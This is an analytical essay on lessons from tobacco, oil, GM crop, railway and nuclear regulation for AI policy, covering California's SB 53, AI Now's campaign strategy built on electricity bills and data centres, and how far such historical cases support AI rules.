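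Lawsuits brought out tobacco companies' research only after decades of illness, and one report concludes from this that AI developers should disclose their own research on risks. It adds that disclosure is not enough, because a company can still mislead people about public evidence, so someone independent has to check its claims. It also argues that openness would protect careful developers from expensive lawsuits.

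Forecasts count as evidence in the energy case. Oil companies' models predicted warming well before most of the damage occurred, and a government can likewise act on tests of what an AI model might do. The report also argues that outside assessment of the oil companies' research could have led to better climate policy. This is less convincing, because much the same conclusions were already public and climate policy lacked political support more than information.

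Bommasani and colleagues avoid claiming that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies. They also describe rules that worked without ruining an industry, such as building codes and seat belt requirements.

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, takes up the report's first lesson. In its analysis, the California State Assembly says the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations" and calls it much narrower than SB 1047. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report certain safety incidents. But the law doesn't require an outside audit, so it largely leaves out the report's second lesson. Legislators also removed a provision that would have let the attorney general update the law's definitions, according to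 Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The report therefore helped to produce a constraint, though only a disclosure requirement. Its historical comparisons were probably not the main reason the law passed. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored the bill, said the bill wrote into law voluntary safety commitments that several developers had already made. Companies have less reason to fight a law that requires what they already do.

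### AI Now's case for starting with wages and bills

In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the technology industry, argued that campaigners had been talking about AI in the wrong terms, because most people could not connect warnings about extinction or technical debates about bias with their own lives. It recommended joining fights that people already cared about, such as those over electricity bills, tax breaks for data centres, and companies' use of personal data to set each customer's price or each worker's pay. Unions, environmental groups and campaigns for cheaper power would then become allies.

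Harrison drew a similar conclusion from the GM protests, whose slogans attacked Monsanto more than they explained risks. He advised AI's opponents to talk about injustice and name those responsible. He thought talk of a 10 percent chance of extinction would not bring many people out to protest.

AI Now did not test its proposed strategy, but based it on examples, such as the local campaigns that delayed data centres in Chile and the Netherlands. Events since then have supported the part about data centres. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* cites an Indiana utility's finding that data centres create a hundredth as many jobs per unit of power as other industries, a point that opponents can easily make at council meetings. The group had also hoped to build on anger at DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, but the office had largely ceased to exist by the end of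 2025.

It is less clear that a fight over electricity bills will grow into a fight over AI. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treats disputes over land as a proxy for wider anxiety about jobs and daily life. If that is right, cheaper electricity won't satisfy opponents of data centers, although most of them give local reasons for their opposition.

### Six ways in which AI may be different

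Tobacco's victims were already ill when they sued, while many of the harms people fear from AI lie in the future. The GM case is the best precedent for acting before harm is proven, because European governments did so without a single proven victim. Casper and colleagues add that a clean safety record can mislead, since the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. These arguments are useful with legislators and planning boards, which may act on a forecast, but less so in court, where a plaintiff normally has to show an injury.

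AI is also useful to far more people than GM soya was. But the railways were at least as useful to nineteenth-century farmers, who still persuaded several states to cap freight rates in the 1870s. Congress began to regulate the railways in 1887. The farmers wanted fairer treatment from the railways rather than fewer trains, so the precedent supports rules on company conduct more than it supports a halt. Harrison points out that even a ban on training more powerful models would let people keep the ones they already use.

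Companies argue that any limit on American developers would hand the lead to China. Harrison replies that Sweden gave up a nuclear weapons programme during the Cold War, and that Germany closed its last reactors during an energy crisis. Local opponents may not care about the race with China. In Indiana, the consumer advocate Kerwin Olson told Fortune (2025) that people whose bills had risen and whose children slept in the basement to escape the noise were "not thinking about China".

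None of this fully answers the China argument for the most capable models, because neither Sweden nor Germany was giving up a lead in a race. According to Hatz, the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology in 1946, and the Soviet Union refused because it saw the proposal as a way to preserve America's advantage. A treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came only after each superpower could destroy the other. The China argument has little force against rules on chatbots for children, because those rules would hardly affect who builds the strongest model.

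Speed is a particular problem for lawsuits. The United States required seat belts in new cars nine years after Volvo introduced the modern version in 1959, and Bommasani and colleagues think society has only a fraction of that time to regulate AI. Public opinion can also change quickly, as it did on GM crops in about three years. A law that requires testing can cover every later model, so legislators don't need to pass a new one for each release.

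No court can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts this with nuclear fission, which needs rare materials and complex facilities. Nobody can recall PFAS or CFCs either, but governments still restricted them to prevent further releases. Several works in Hatz's review propose controlling advanced chips much as treaties control uranium, since developers need large numbers of them to train the next model. However, chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and controls on them do little about models already in circulation. AI Impacts adds that a data centre training a dangerous model can look the same from outside as one updating a search engine.

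Some AI companies ask for regulation. People who commented on a draft of the California report argued that AI developers are more cooperative than tobacco or oil companies were, because they voluntarily publish safety reports and test results. But Philip Morris supported the 2009 tobacco law and DuPont supported limits on CFCs when they stood to gain from them. To interpret a company's support for a law, one therefore needs to know whether the law would require the company to do anything new.

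### Agreement between the studies, and claims that rest on one case

Casper and colleagues, like the California report, argue that governments should make developers disclose what they know before anyone can prove that a catastrophe is coming. This agreement carries more weight than most because Bommasani, who worked on the California report, had also helped write the call for "evidence-based" AI policy that Casper and colleagues criticised.

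Harrison and AI Impacts agree that memorable accidents turn people against a technology and keep them opposed for decades. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because they share two of their main examples, nuclear power and sunlight reflection. The California report's history of the internet contains a counterexample. In 1988 a student's program, the Morris worm, infected 5 to 10 percent of computers connected to the internet within a day. A court convicted the student, but the weaknesses in the network's design remained. No movement was demanding a safer internet comparable to the GM campaign in Europe, which had been organising for a decade before its shocks occurred.

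Other claims rest on a single case. *Taming Tobacco*, a 2026 essay about how to restrain technology companies, argues that lawsuits, regulation and public pressure worked only in combination, over decades. That is a fair description of tobacco as a whole, but one industry's history can't establish that all three were necessary. California's Proposition 99, for example, cut cigarette sales substantially without a lawsuit. The claim that an unrelated scare can turn the public against a technology comes from GM crops, and the claim that a small group of scientists can make a whole line of research taboo comes mainly from sunlight reflection. AI has far more researchers than that field ever had, and many of them have already committed their careers to it.
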